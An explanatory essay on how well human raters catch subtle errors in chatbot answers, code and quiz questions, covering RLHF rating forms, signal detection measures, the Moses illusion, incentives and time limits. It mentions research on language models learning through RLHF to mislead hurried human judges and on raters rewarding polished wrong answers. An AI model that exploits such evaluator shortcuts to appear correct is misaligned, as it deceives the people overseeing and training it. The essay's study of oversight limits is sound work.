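# How often human raters catch subtle errors, and how time and effort limit them

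## What raters do and how their error detection is measured

Human raters judge the quality or correctness of work such as exam essays, translations, computer programs and chatbot answers. Schools and testing companies use these judgments to mark students, and AI companies use them to compare and train their systems. Many errors are obvious on a quick reading. Subtle errors are those a rater can find only by looking up a fact, following the reasoning step by step or running the code. These checks take time, and a rater with a queue of items usually has little of it. How many subtle errors raters catch therefore depends a good deal on how their employer sets up the job.

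### The rating task

Companies publish little about how they collect ratings. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training AI systems with such data. The chip maker NVIDIA is a partial exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared over 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The rater sees a conversation and two answers to its last message, each from a different AI model. Answers average about 1,700 characters, and the conversations before them average about 2,600.

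The rater first decides whether the task is fit to rate (a request for medical advice, for instance, is not). The rater then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five properties, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and fills in a set of tick boxes, one of which reads "Contains incorrect information". The rater writes 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score, then picks the better answer, says whether it is slightly better, better or much better, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools.

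Other employers ask for different things, and some want only a single score or a thumbs up. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, gave each an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer contained made-up facts. The instructions also determined how much an error should count. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

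Even just choosing between two answers is slow if the rater reads both. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. The average was only 455 seconds when raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked, so reading seems to take most of the time.

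Developers use the ratings to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answers raters will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the developers adjust it until the gap between two scores matches the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other. In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, a gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. One ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairs for training the reward model. The chatbot then writes new answers, which the reward model scores without human raters. The developers adjust the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If raters preferred an answer because they missed an error in it, that preference affects the reward model just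 as a sound one would.

### Checking the content and judging the look

A rater can judge correctness by checking the content or by relying on surface features such as length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone. The completed form may look the same either way, but relying on surface features saves minutes on every item. Raters may be drawn to this shortcut if people spend as little mental effort as a task seems to allow, which psychologists call the cognitive miser view.

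In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds took shortcuts by skimming and matching keywords. When an answer was fluent and well organised, they tended to fill in its gaps mentally and treat speculative claims as reasonable elaborations. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives a rougher, numerical hint of such shortcuts. People compared outputs of known quality levels and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. Under one assumption about the influence of length, about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. This doesn't necessarily mean that raters rewarded padding, since a better answer may be longer because it covers more.

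Surface features give some evidence of accuracy, because a careless writer often gets both the prose and the facts wrong. But a subtle error, by definition, doesn't show on the surface, so a rater who judges by appearance alone is unlikely to find it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Three rates describe how well raters catch errors when they judge one answer at a time. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers they reject. The false approval rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers they accept, so it equals one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers they reject.

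Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The rater catches 15 of the wrong answers and misses the other 15. Of the 70 correct answers, the rater rejects 7 and approves 63. So 15 of the 78 approved answers, or 19%, are wrong. The table shows what happens at the same two rates when only 5 of the 100 answers are wrong. Some of its counts end in .5 because they are averages over many such batches.

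| | 30 of 100 wrong | 5 of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 15 | 2.5 |
| Wrong answers approved | 15 | 2.5 |
| Correct answers rejected | 7 | 9.5 |
| Correct answers approved | 63 | 85.5 |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 19% | 2.8% |
| Correct share of rejected answers | 32% | 79% |

The rater is no better at finding errors in the second batch, but the approved answers contain far fewer of them. A much larger share of the rejections are unjustified, nearly four in five. The overall percentage of right verdicts is even more misleading. It rises from 78% to 88%, but someone who approved all 100 answers unread would score 70% on the first batch and 95% on the second, where they would outscore the rater.

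None of this applies directly when raters compare two answers. If only one answer contains an error, a rater who guesses will choose the correct one half the time, so 50% accuracy corresponds to finding no errors. Choosing an answer also doesn't mean the rater approves of it. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just the better of those available, and all of them may be wrong.

### Sensitivity and threshold

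A rater can raise the detection rate by rejecting more outputs, without getting better at spotting errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that if false alarms carry no limit or penalty, a rater could detect every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates a rater's ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs from their general tendency to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

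Suppose that each answer leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The rater rejects an answer when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A rater with a strict threshold rejects on slight suspicion, and one with a lenient threshold needs a lot of it. (Psychologists call the second rater "conservative", meaning slow to report a signal. Here the signal is an error, so the conservative rater is the one who is easy on the work.)

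Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the detection rate alone cannot separate a loss of sensitivity from a greater reluctance to report, since either one lowers it. The false alarm rate can distinguish them. When detections fall, false alarms rise if sensitivity has dropped, but fall too if the observer has only become more reluctant to report. This test fails when there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, because they then have no room to fall.

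The usual formulas, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity, c the threshold, H the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The rater in the worked example has a d′ of 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 and a c of 0.64, on the lenient side. Compare someone who catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects half of the correct ones. That person's d′ is 1.28 too, with a c of −0.64. Given the batch with 30 wrong answers, this stricter rater approves only 38, of which 3 are wrong, and throws out 35 good ones to get there.

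A higher detection rate can go with lower sensitivity. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, an article on how people judge sentences, has a toy data set with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. The detection rate is 80%, but d′ is only about 1.10. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors in any test of checking, since people can score higher on a test that counts only hits by flagging more statements. It also addresses tests with few errors, where people often catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. The standard correction adds half a hit to the hits and one to the number of errors, so that three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. The same adjustment applies to false alarms.

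Sensitivity is the part that checking can improve, though perhaps with diminishing returns. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the evidence the checker gathers. To raise the detection rate from 50% to 90% while keeping false alarms at 10%, the checker must double d′ and therefore needs four times the evidence. Evidence accumulates less evenly in real checking, since one look at the right source may settle whether there is an error, but the model gives some idea of why thorough checking takes so much effort.

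The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If both kinds matter equally, a rater facing 30 wrong answers in 100 should reject an answer when the evidence is at least about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one. With 5 wrong answers in 100, the ratio must be at least 19 (95/5). A sensible rater would therefore become more lenient as errors grew rarer, so the fixed rates in the table are a simplification.

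People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, enough to create a safety problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on visual search, including simulated baggage screening and medical images. Rarity alone has raised the share of missed targets from 10% to as much as 30–40%, mainly because observers became less willing to report a target, not because they saw less well. In some tasks this shift appeared only when observers got feedback on their accuracy. In certain classification tasks without feedback, observers instead counted more items as targets. Reading an argument is a different task from scanning an X-ray, so the size of the effect may not transfer, and for raters who never learn whether they were right, even the direction is uncertain.

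### Planted errors and natural errors

To calculate any of these rates, experimenters need to know which answers are wrong. They can plant errors, or they can collect errors that arose naturally and compare the raters' verdicts with a gold label, the answer that the experimenter treats as true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used naturally occurring errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For questions about a long text, their gold labels came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. For programs, they used automatic tests, 34 per problem on average. Gold labels can themselves be mistaken, and a rater who spots an error that the experts or tests missed is recorded as raising a false alarm.

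Planting errors gives the experimenter a definite error to look for, which helps when many answers contain nothing seriously wrong. It also lets the experimenter decide how hard the test will be. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study of code review at OpenAI, used both planted and natural errors. For the planted set, contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and were supposed to confirm that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural set consisted of code in which an earlier rater had already pointed out a clear problem. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. The natural bugs were easier to catch, as one would expect, since someone had already caught each of them. A set built this way leaves out whatever the first raters missed. Raters did miss errors, since AI reviewers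 found hundreds in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

If one group of raters catches 40% of planted errors and another catches 70% of natural errors, the gap may reflect differences between the two sets of errors more than differences between the raters. Scoring can also differ. With a planted error, the experimenter often checks whether the rater named that particular fault, whereas a rater scored against a gold label of "wrong" gets credit for any rejection, even one made for a bad reason. If every item contains a planted error, raters may notice and become stricter than they would be at work.

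### Agreement and accuracy

Gold labels are expensive, and many projects instead report how often raters agree with one another. Two raters who approve every answer agree perfectly but catch no errors. If two raters like the one in the worked example judge the first batch, and their slips are independent, they will agree 72% of the time while each misses half the errors. With only 5 wrong answers in the batch, agreement rises to 80%, though each rater still misses half the errors. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and described it as quite high. Those raters were ranking answers, so the similarity to the 72% above is a coincidence, but agreement at that level is compatible with many missed errors.

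Some of the agreement in published datasets comes from how their makers clean them. Wang and colleagues gathered three to five ratings per pair, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 on the remaining data (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This filtering removes careless ratings, but it could also remove the rating of the only one of five raters who looked up a claim, found it false and marked the answer down.

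Agreement can still be good evidence when raters examine the content. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) studied scientific citations that misrepresent their sources. Two annotators independently labelled small samples of 15 and 49 citations, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.63. An expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels in the first group and all of them in the second. Those kappas are well below NVIDIA's, but the expert's check provides some evidence that the labels are right.

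Wen and colleagues had several human verdicts and automatic tests for each program, so they could compare the raters' agreement with their accuracy. The raters' judgments correlated with one another at 0.63 but with actual correctness at only 0.49. Most of the raters had checked the programs by running a few simple tests, and a program that fails only on complicated inputs will pass such tests no matter who runs them.

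## Why people answer without checking

Testing a program thoroughly takes work, so a rater might stop after a few simple inputs. But people also miss errors they could catch in seconds using what they already know. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People usually answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's.

### The Moses illusion

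Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They gave people general-knowledge questions and warned them that some might be faulty and impossible to answer. Four of the questions contained a wrong name or detail. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants answered 52.3% of these as though nothing was wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. An article in The Conversation puts the figure for the ark question at 80%. Participants can't have just skipped the wrong name, because the illusion persisted when Erickson and Mattson had them read each question aloud before answering.

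People are more likely to miss a wrong name when it is closely related to the right one. The illusion disappears if the question says that Nixon, rather than Moses, took the animals onto the ark. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of such experiments. In one by van Oostendorp and de Mul, Dutch readers accepted 29% of false statements when the substitute was closely related to the right name, and 16% when the link was weaker. The rest of the sentence also affects whether people notice an error. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Between 26% and 46% spotted the problem when the accident was a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People associate plane crashes with deaths, so the question sounds reasonable.

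Reder and her colleagues explain these results by partial matching, in which readers compare the gist of a question with what they remember and answer if enough of it agrees. *The Moses illusion*, an article that reviews this work, describes a quick first pass that flags possible mismatches and a careful second pass that happens only if the first flags something. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water, so the first pass flags nothing and the second never happens. People often misspeak in conversation, and this tolerance helps listeners understand them, but it also makes raters most likely to miss the errors that most resemble the truth.

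Readers are much more likely to notice an error when the sentence directs their attention to the incorrect word. In a French experiment in Büttner's table, Brédart and Modolo found that readers accepted 9.2% of false statements when the false name was in an opening phrase of the form "It was X who...", and 34.1% when that phrase contained some other word. A rater's employer can rarely point to the suspect word, because the employer doesn't know where the errors are either.

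General warnings help much less. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an answer to all 40 questions, half of them faulty, and told participants when to use it. The 98 students in the first experiment still fell for 49% of the faulty questions. A later experiment with 200 people online used a clearer label, "This question can't be answered in this form", and tested everyone's knowledge afterwards. Participants fell for about 54% of the faulty questions, and for 52% of those where they knew the right fact.

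The same researchers then tested whether paying for accuracy would help, in two experiments with 613 students. In the best-paid group, each right answer earned 30 cents and each wrong one cost 30 cents, so a perfect score brought €12 on top of the basic fee. This group fell for 39% of the faulty questions, compared with 45% in the group without incentives. But it identified hardly any more of them as faulty. Most of the difference came from students choosing "don't know" more often, which carried no penalty.

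Instructions had a larger effect in another experiment that Büttner lists. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans found that participants told to put accuracy first missed 18.3% of the errors, while those told to balance accuracy with speed missed 32.9%. The accuracy-first group also raised more false alarms, so part of its advantage may have come from being more willing to report an error.

### The bat and the ball

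The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick published in 2005, measures something similar with short puzzles. According to *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018), a wrong answer comes to mind automatically for each of the test's three questions. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

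When anyone who can add could reject the tempting answer, failure suggests that people didn't try, but some questions require more knowledge. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave a seven-question version of the test to 121 people working alone, who got 45.8% of the answers right. Scores vary widely with the question. In the five-question version in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), 90% of people solved the easiest item but only 8.4% solved the hardest, which asked for the chance of at least one head in three coin tosses. The answer is 87.5%, because the chance of three tails is one in eight. Someone who has never learned to work out such probabilities could think hard about this question and still get it wrong.

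A low score can therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of effort. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) raises a related doubt. People who say they enjoy thinking hard score higher on the test, as expected if it measures deliberation, but the number of intuitive wrong answers people give doesn't seem to correlate with how much they say they trust their intuition.

### Misers and two systems

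Psychologists and economists have several names for the habit of stopping early. In the 1950s Herbert Simon introduced "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing rater reads only until the answer seems acceptable. In the 1980s the social psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor popularised the term "cognitive miser" for someone who could think harder but prefers not to. The two ideas overlap, but Simon emphasised the limits of what people can know and compute.

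Dual-process theory offers a possible explanation. In the versions that Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman developed, fast, effortless thinking (System 1) produces a first answer, and slow, effortful thinking (System 2) may correct it. Evans held that people turn to slow thinking only when they notice a conflict or feel uncertain. Stanovich added a distinction between the capacity to reason and the disposition to use it. A rater with a doctorate may be very capable of careful reasoning but have little inclination to do it by the two-hundredth answer of the week.

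The theory has had critics for years. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, for example, argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments follow the same principles. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that the features of each supposed system (fast, effortless, unconscious and so on) don't reliably occur together. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested a more specific claim, that people avoid the illusion by reconsidering their first answer. In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 questions, half of them faulty. Participants had five seconds to give a first answer while keeping a pattern of crosses in memory, which left little room for deliberation. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

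Participants handled 20.4% of the faulty questions correctly on the first attempt and 35.9% on the second. They were wrong both times on 63% of the questions, right both times on 19%, and corrected themselves on 17%. So more than half of the correct final answers were already correct on the first attempt, when participants had little time to deliberate. Participants who gave wrong answers were less confident in them than in their answers to sound questions. They seem to have sensed a problem, even under time pressure, but mostly didn't act on it.

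A separate group that answered only once, with no time limit, did about as well overall as the main group did at the end, which suggests that people weren't repeating their first answer to look consistent. This is discouraging for raters, because people who had unlimited time and already knew the answer still got nearly two thirds of the faulty questions wrong. However, they earned a flat £1.20 for about 12 minutes, so they had no financial reason to take longer.

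### When a check is worth its cost

Low effort may be reasonable, because time and attention are scarce and someone who checked everything would get little else done. Economists who work on Christopher Sims's idea of "rational inattention" treat attention as a limited resource that people direct to where it is most useful. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a similar idea in cognitive science, "resource rationality", in which a way of thinking is judged by weighing its results against the time and effort it takes.

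Applied to rating, this gives a simple rule. Check when

p × v > c,

where p is the chance that the item contains an error, v is the value of catching it and c is the cost of the check. (If the check finds only half of the errors, halve the left side.)

Suppose a rater earns 90 cents per answer and spends three minutes on each when not checking, which comes to 30 cents a minute. A proper check takes five more minutes, so it costs the rater $1.50 in lost earnings. If 30% of answers contain errors, checking pays only when catching an error is worth more than $5 to the rater. That threshold rises to $30 if 5% of answers contain errors, and to $150 if 1% do.

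If the employer offers $8 for every error caught, a check brings in $2.40 on average when 30% of answers contain errors, which makes it worth doing. When only 5% do, a check brings in 40 cents and isn't worth doing. Doubling the fee to $1.80 per answer would discourage checking, because it doubles the value of the rater's time. A check would then cost $3 in lost earnings, so even with the $8 bonus the rater would lose money by checking at the higher error rate. Higher pay could still help if it made raters afraid of losing the job and the employer inspected their work. Raters paid by the hour lose no earnings by checking, though it takes effort and may get them reprimanded for slowness.

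The v in the rule is the value to the rater, which may have little to do with the value to anyone else. If nobody will discover the oversight, a rater gains nothing by catching an error that would cost a company thousands of dollars, so skipping the check can be sensible for the rater.

There is some evidence that people respond to the frequency of errors as the rule suggests. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught more faulty questions when these were more common, but still missed many. Missing an error also made people more likely to use the false detail when answering later questions.

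The accounts differ on whether more money or time should increase checking. A cognitive miser dislikes thinking even when there is time for it, so extra time should change little, but a large enough reward for accuracy should overcome the reluctance. A satisficer will check more only if the reward raises their standard for "good enough". Under dual-process theory, both money and time should help, provided that something alerts the person to a problem and they have the skill to solve it. On the resource-rational view, a bonus for accuracy should increase checking, but a higher flat fee should not. Extra time should help if the rater has nothing better to do with it. If partial matching is the cause, neither money nor time will help much unless it changes what people look at.

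Speckmann and Unkelbach's payments are a fair test of this, and the simple rule predicts their results poorly. A student in the best-paid group who missed nine faulty questions could have earned €5.40 more by catching them all, since each catch would have turned a 30-cent loss into a 30-cent gain. That is good pay for rereading 40 short questions, yet this group fell for only about one faulty question fewer than the group without incentives. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that avoiding effort plays only a minor part in the illusion, and that partial matching explains it better.

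One defense of the rule, which seems right, is that people act on the error rate they perceive. Someone who has just missed nine errors doesn't know it, and may reasonably see nothing to gain from a second look. But the rule applies only once a rater has an estimate of p, and p is hard to estimate when errors are subtle. A rater who estimates it from a quick reading will put it lowest for the most polished answers, whether or not they are correct.

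### Following an AI that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave's experiments put people in a position closer to a chatbot rater's, with a fluent answer to read and the option of thinking it through. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball type. Most could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) inside the survey as much as they wanted. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short explanation.

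In the first experiment, 238 participants had access to the chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if the advice was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Across all questions, including those where they never opened the chat, their accuracy was 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The 121 people working alone scored 45.8%. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident (77% versus 65%), and their confidence didn't reliably fall as they were exposed to more wrong answers.

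Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates how complete this surrender was. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who followed bad advice would have given the same answer alone. The loss of 14 percentage points relative to people working alone is a better measure of the harm. Someone may also follow an answer after reading the explanation carefully and finding it convincing, which isn't surrender in the ordinary sense.

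Relying on the AI wasn't a bad policy overall, either. If the AI was right half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. At these rates, access would have raised accuracy even if the AI had been right on only 37% of the questions. Shaw and Nave say that such deference isn't inherently irrational. But it is a poor way to find the AI's mistakes, which is a rater's job.

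The second experiment added a 30-second limit per question for about half of its 485 people. The third gave about half of its 450 people a bonus of 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they were right. Each person also answered one question without the chatbot, as a baseline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The two right-hand columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

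| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

These frequent users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, and in the second experiment they trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less than the others, so a comparison with the baseline is only approximate. (They did equally well on a short intelligence test.)

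The time limit lowered accuracy in every condition. This may be partly because Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if time ran out. The limit didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Among all participants who consulted the chatbot, those with a time limit followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, and those without one followed 74.6%.

The bonus and feedback had a clearer effect on how people treated the advice. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, though they still accepted the other 58%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious. This improvement is much larger than the one Speckmann and Unkelbach got by paying people. The puzzles are easier to check than the Moses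 questions, since a person can redo the sum, and the feedback showed participants how often they were going wrong. In the checking rule, the bonus raised v and the feedback corrected p. Shaw and Nave always gave the two together, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

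## What time limits do to judgments

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit lowered accuracy, as hurrying usually does. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it as a seemingly inescapable property of choice in animals from insects to primates. Companies that buy ratings also set time limits, and Google's contract raters have worked under them. How much a limit lowers accuracy depends on what the rater would have done with the extra time.

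### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

The usual mathematical account of the tradeoff is the drift-diffusion model. It can describe, for example, a person who watches a screen of jittering dots, a few of which move together to the left or right, and decides which way those few are going. Each moment brings a little evidence, some of it misleading. In the model, the person keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The person answers "right" when the total reaches a threshold, z, and "left" when it reaches −z.

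The total moves towards the correct threshold at an average rate A, called the drift, while random noise of strength c pushes it both ways. Sometimes a run of misleading evidence carries it to the wrong threshold first. A higher threshold makes this error less likely because the noise has more time to average out, but the total takes longer to reach it.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for the simplest case, in which both answers are equally likely and the person may take as long as they like:

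accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Az/c²))

average decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. In the table, A and c are 1 and time is in seconds. The last column shows the accuracy of someone who has to answer at exactly the time given in the second column.

| Threshold z | Average time | Accuracy, free timing | Accuracy, fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
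| 0.5 | 0.23 s | 73% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.76 s | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | 1.93 s | 98% | 92% |

A person who must answer sooner has to lower the threshold. Lowering it from 2 to 1 cuts the time by more than half but raises the error rate from about 2% to 12%. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 saves another half second and raises the error rate to 27%.

The fixed-time figures come from a second formula, in which accuracy is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below A√T/c, where T is the time allowed. They are lower than the free-timing figures, although the average time is the same. With free timing, a person stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is mixed. A fixed time gives the clear items more time than they need and the mixed items too little. If rating works at all like this, an employer with two minutes available per item should let raters average two minutes instead of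 cutting off every item at two.

### Hurrying when there is no need

Telling people to hurry can by itself lower their accuracy. In an experiment in *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, people told to stress accuracy took 593 milliseconds on average and were right 98% of the time. When told to stress speed, the same people took 498 milliseconds and were right 90% of the time, a fivefold increase in errors.

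Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, gave ten people the moving-dots task and paid them about one cent for each correct answer. Participants were right 96% of the time in the opening sessions, which had no deadline, and 90% of the time with a deadline of either 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. Both figures cover only answers given within 800 milliseconds, so slow answers cut off by the deadline don't explain the drop.

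Most answers would have met the deadlines anyway. On the days with deadlines, participants also did some blocks without one, and in those blocks only 9% of answers took longer than 800 milliseconds and 3% longer than 1,000. Yet accuracy in those blocks was 94%, four points higher than under either deadline, which suggests that the deadlines made participants rush even when they had enough time. A rater with five minutes per item may likewise rush the items that need only two, though time limits may not affect decisions of several minutes in the same way as decisions of half a second.

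In theory, the best way to meet a deadline is to lower the threshold for answering gradually as time runs out. Karşılar and colleagues found little sign that people do this. Slower answers were only slightly less accurate, and their accuracy never fell to the level of guessing. These decisions may be too quick for people to adjust the threshold while making them.

### When a deadline removes a step

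The drift-diffusion model suits decisions like these. According to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, researchers typically apply it to very fast choices between two options, though some have tried it on tasks that take several seconds. Looking for a subtle error usually takes much longer, and the evidence doesn't arrive steadily.

Suppose a chatbot's answer gives the number of patients in a drug trial as 400, when the published report gives it as 40. A rater needs one minute to read the answer, two to find the report and one to locate the number. A five-minute limit leaves enough time for this check, but a three-minute limit stops the rater before the last step, so the rater has to judge the answer by whether it seems plausible. A rater who can see that the check won't fit has no reason to start it and may submit a verdict after the first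 minute, so the limit may shorten the work more than the employer intended.

Before the decisive step, the evidence may even point the wrong way, because a polished wrong answer looks better the more of it one skims. In the model, this is a negative drift. If the drift A is −0.5, and z and c are both 1, accuracy is 27%, and doubling the threshold z lowers it to 12%. A rater who skims more before deciding is therefore more cautious by the model's standards but wrong more often. Fuller versions of the model can account for such items because they let the drift vary from one item to the next. To do better, the rater needs a different kind of evidence, which comes from opening the report.

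### Forty seconds with a long story

The clearest example of a time limit that removes a step is in *QuALITY*, a reading test for AI models. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write questions about stories and magazine articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. They then had people answer each question both in a hurry and with plenty of time.

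Five people answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to see the text. The text disappeared after 40 seconds, and they then had five seconds to choose an answer. Someone reading four words a second would get through only 160 words in 40 seconds, so the instructions advised skimming and searching for keywords. Each right answer earned a 20-cent bonus. These readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

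The untimed readers, who came from the same pool of 45 screened workers, read the whole text and then answered all 20 questions about it. They chose the gold-label answer 91.2% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because their own answers helped determine the gold label. As a separate check, Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each of 367 questions, and the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. A majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single reader, so neither figure is an exact measure of one careful person's accuracy, but both are far above 48%.

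Pang and colleagues mixed in some questions that a single keyword search could answer, or that had three obviously silly options. The timed readers got 83.8% of these right, so they weren't simply careless. They also improved with practice, from 39.5% on the real questions in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. The questions probably didn't get easier, because the writers earned a bonus for each sound question that most timed readers got wrong.

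The untimed readers were more accurate, yet they spent only two to three times as long on each question. A batch of ten timed questions took 11 to 12 minutes, or about 70 seconds per question, including the time spent reading the question. The untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes for 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes each, and in that time they also answered three further questions about the quality of every item. They could work this quickly because they read each text once and used it for 20 questions. Each timed question in a batch came from a different text, so even a worker with more time would have had to read a new text for every question. An employer whose raters check many answers against the same document could save time in a similar way by giving all those answers to one rater.

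Pang and colleagues labelled a question "hard" if most of its five timed readers got it wrong. They had already dropped questions that untimed readers found ambiguous or couldn't agree on. The hard subset has 3,360 of the 6,737 questions, or 49.9%. These questions do seem to be harder, since the majority answer of new readers with no time limit was right on 89.1% of them, compared with 97.0% of the others. The size of the subset is little evidence of a difference in difficulty. When timed readers are right about half the time, luck alone would put about half of the questions in the subset even if all were equally difficult.

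Hard questions didn't require reading much more of the passage than easy ones. The untimed readers thought that 26.1% of hard questions needed at least a third of the passage, compared with 21.7% of easy ones. Some hard questions may have been difficult because a keyword search led to the wrong paragraph. Wen and colleagues later took their long-text questions from QuALITY to test whether RLHF teaches a model to mislead judges who have little time.

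### Search results and other quick looks

A shorter limit improved judgments in a different task. People who test search engines need to know which documents are relevant to which topics, and they often pay online workers to decide. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) limited the time for each decision and compared the results with professional assessors' judgments. They found that they could cut the time, and so the cost, without losing quality, and that time limits improved quality overall. The best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

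That is less time than QuALITY's hurried readers had. But a document's title, opening lines and vocabulary usually show what it is about, so a quick look gives workers most of the evidence they need. In this task, these surface features are a large part of what workers are supposed to judge. This would explain why a time limit does little harm, but not why it helps. Perhaps the limit keeps workers from getting distracted or talking themselves out of a sound first impression.

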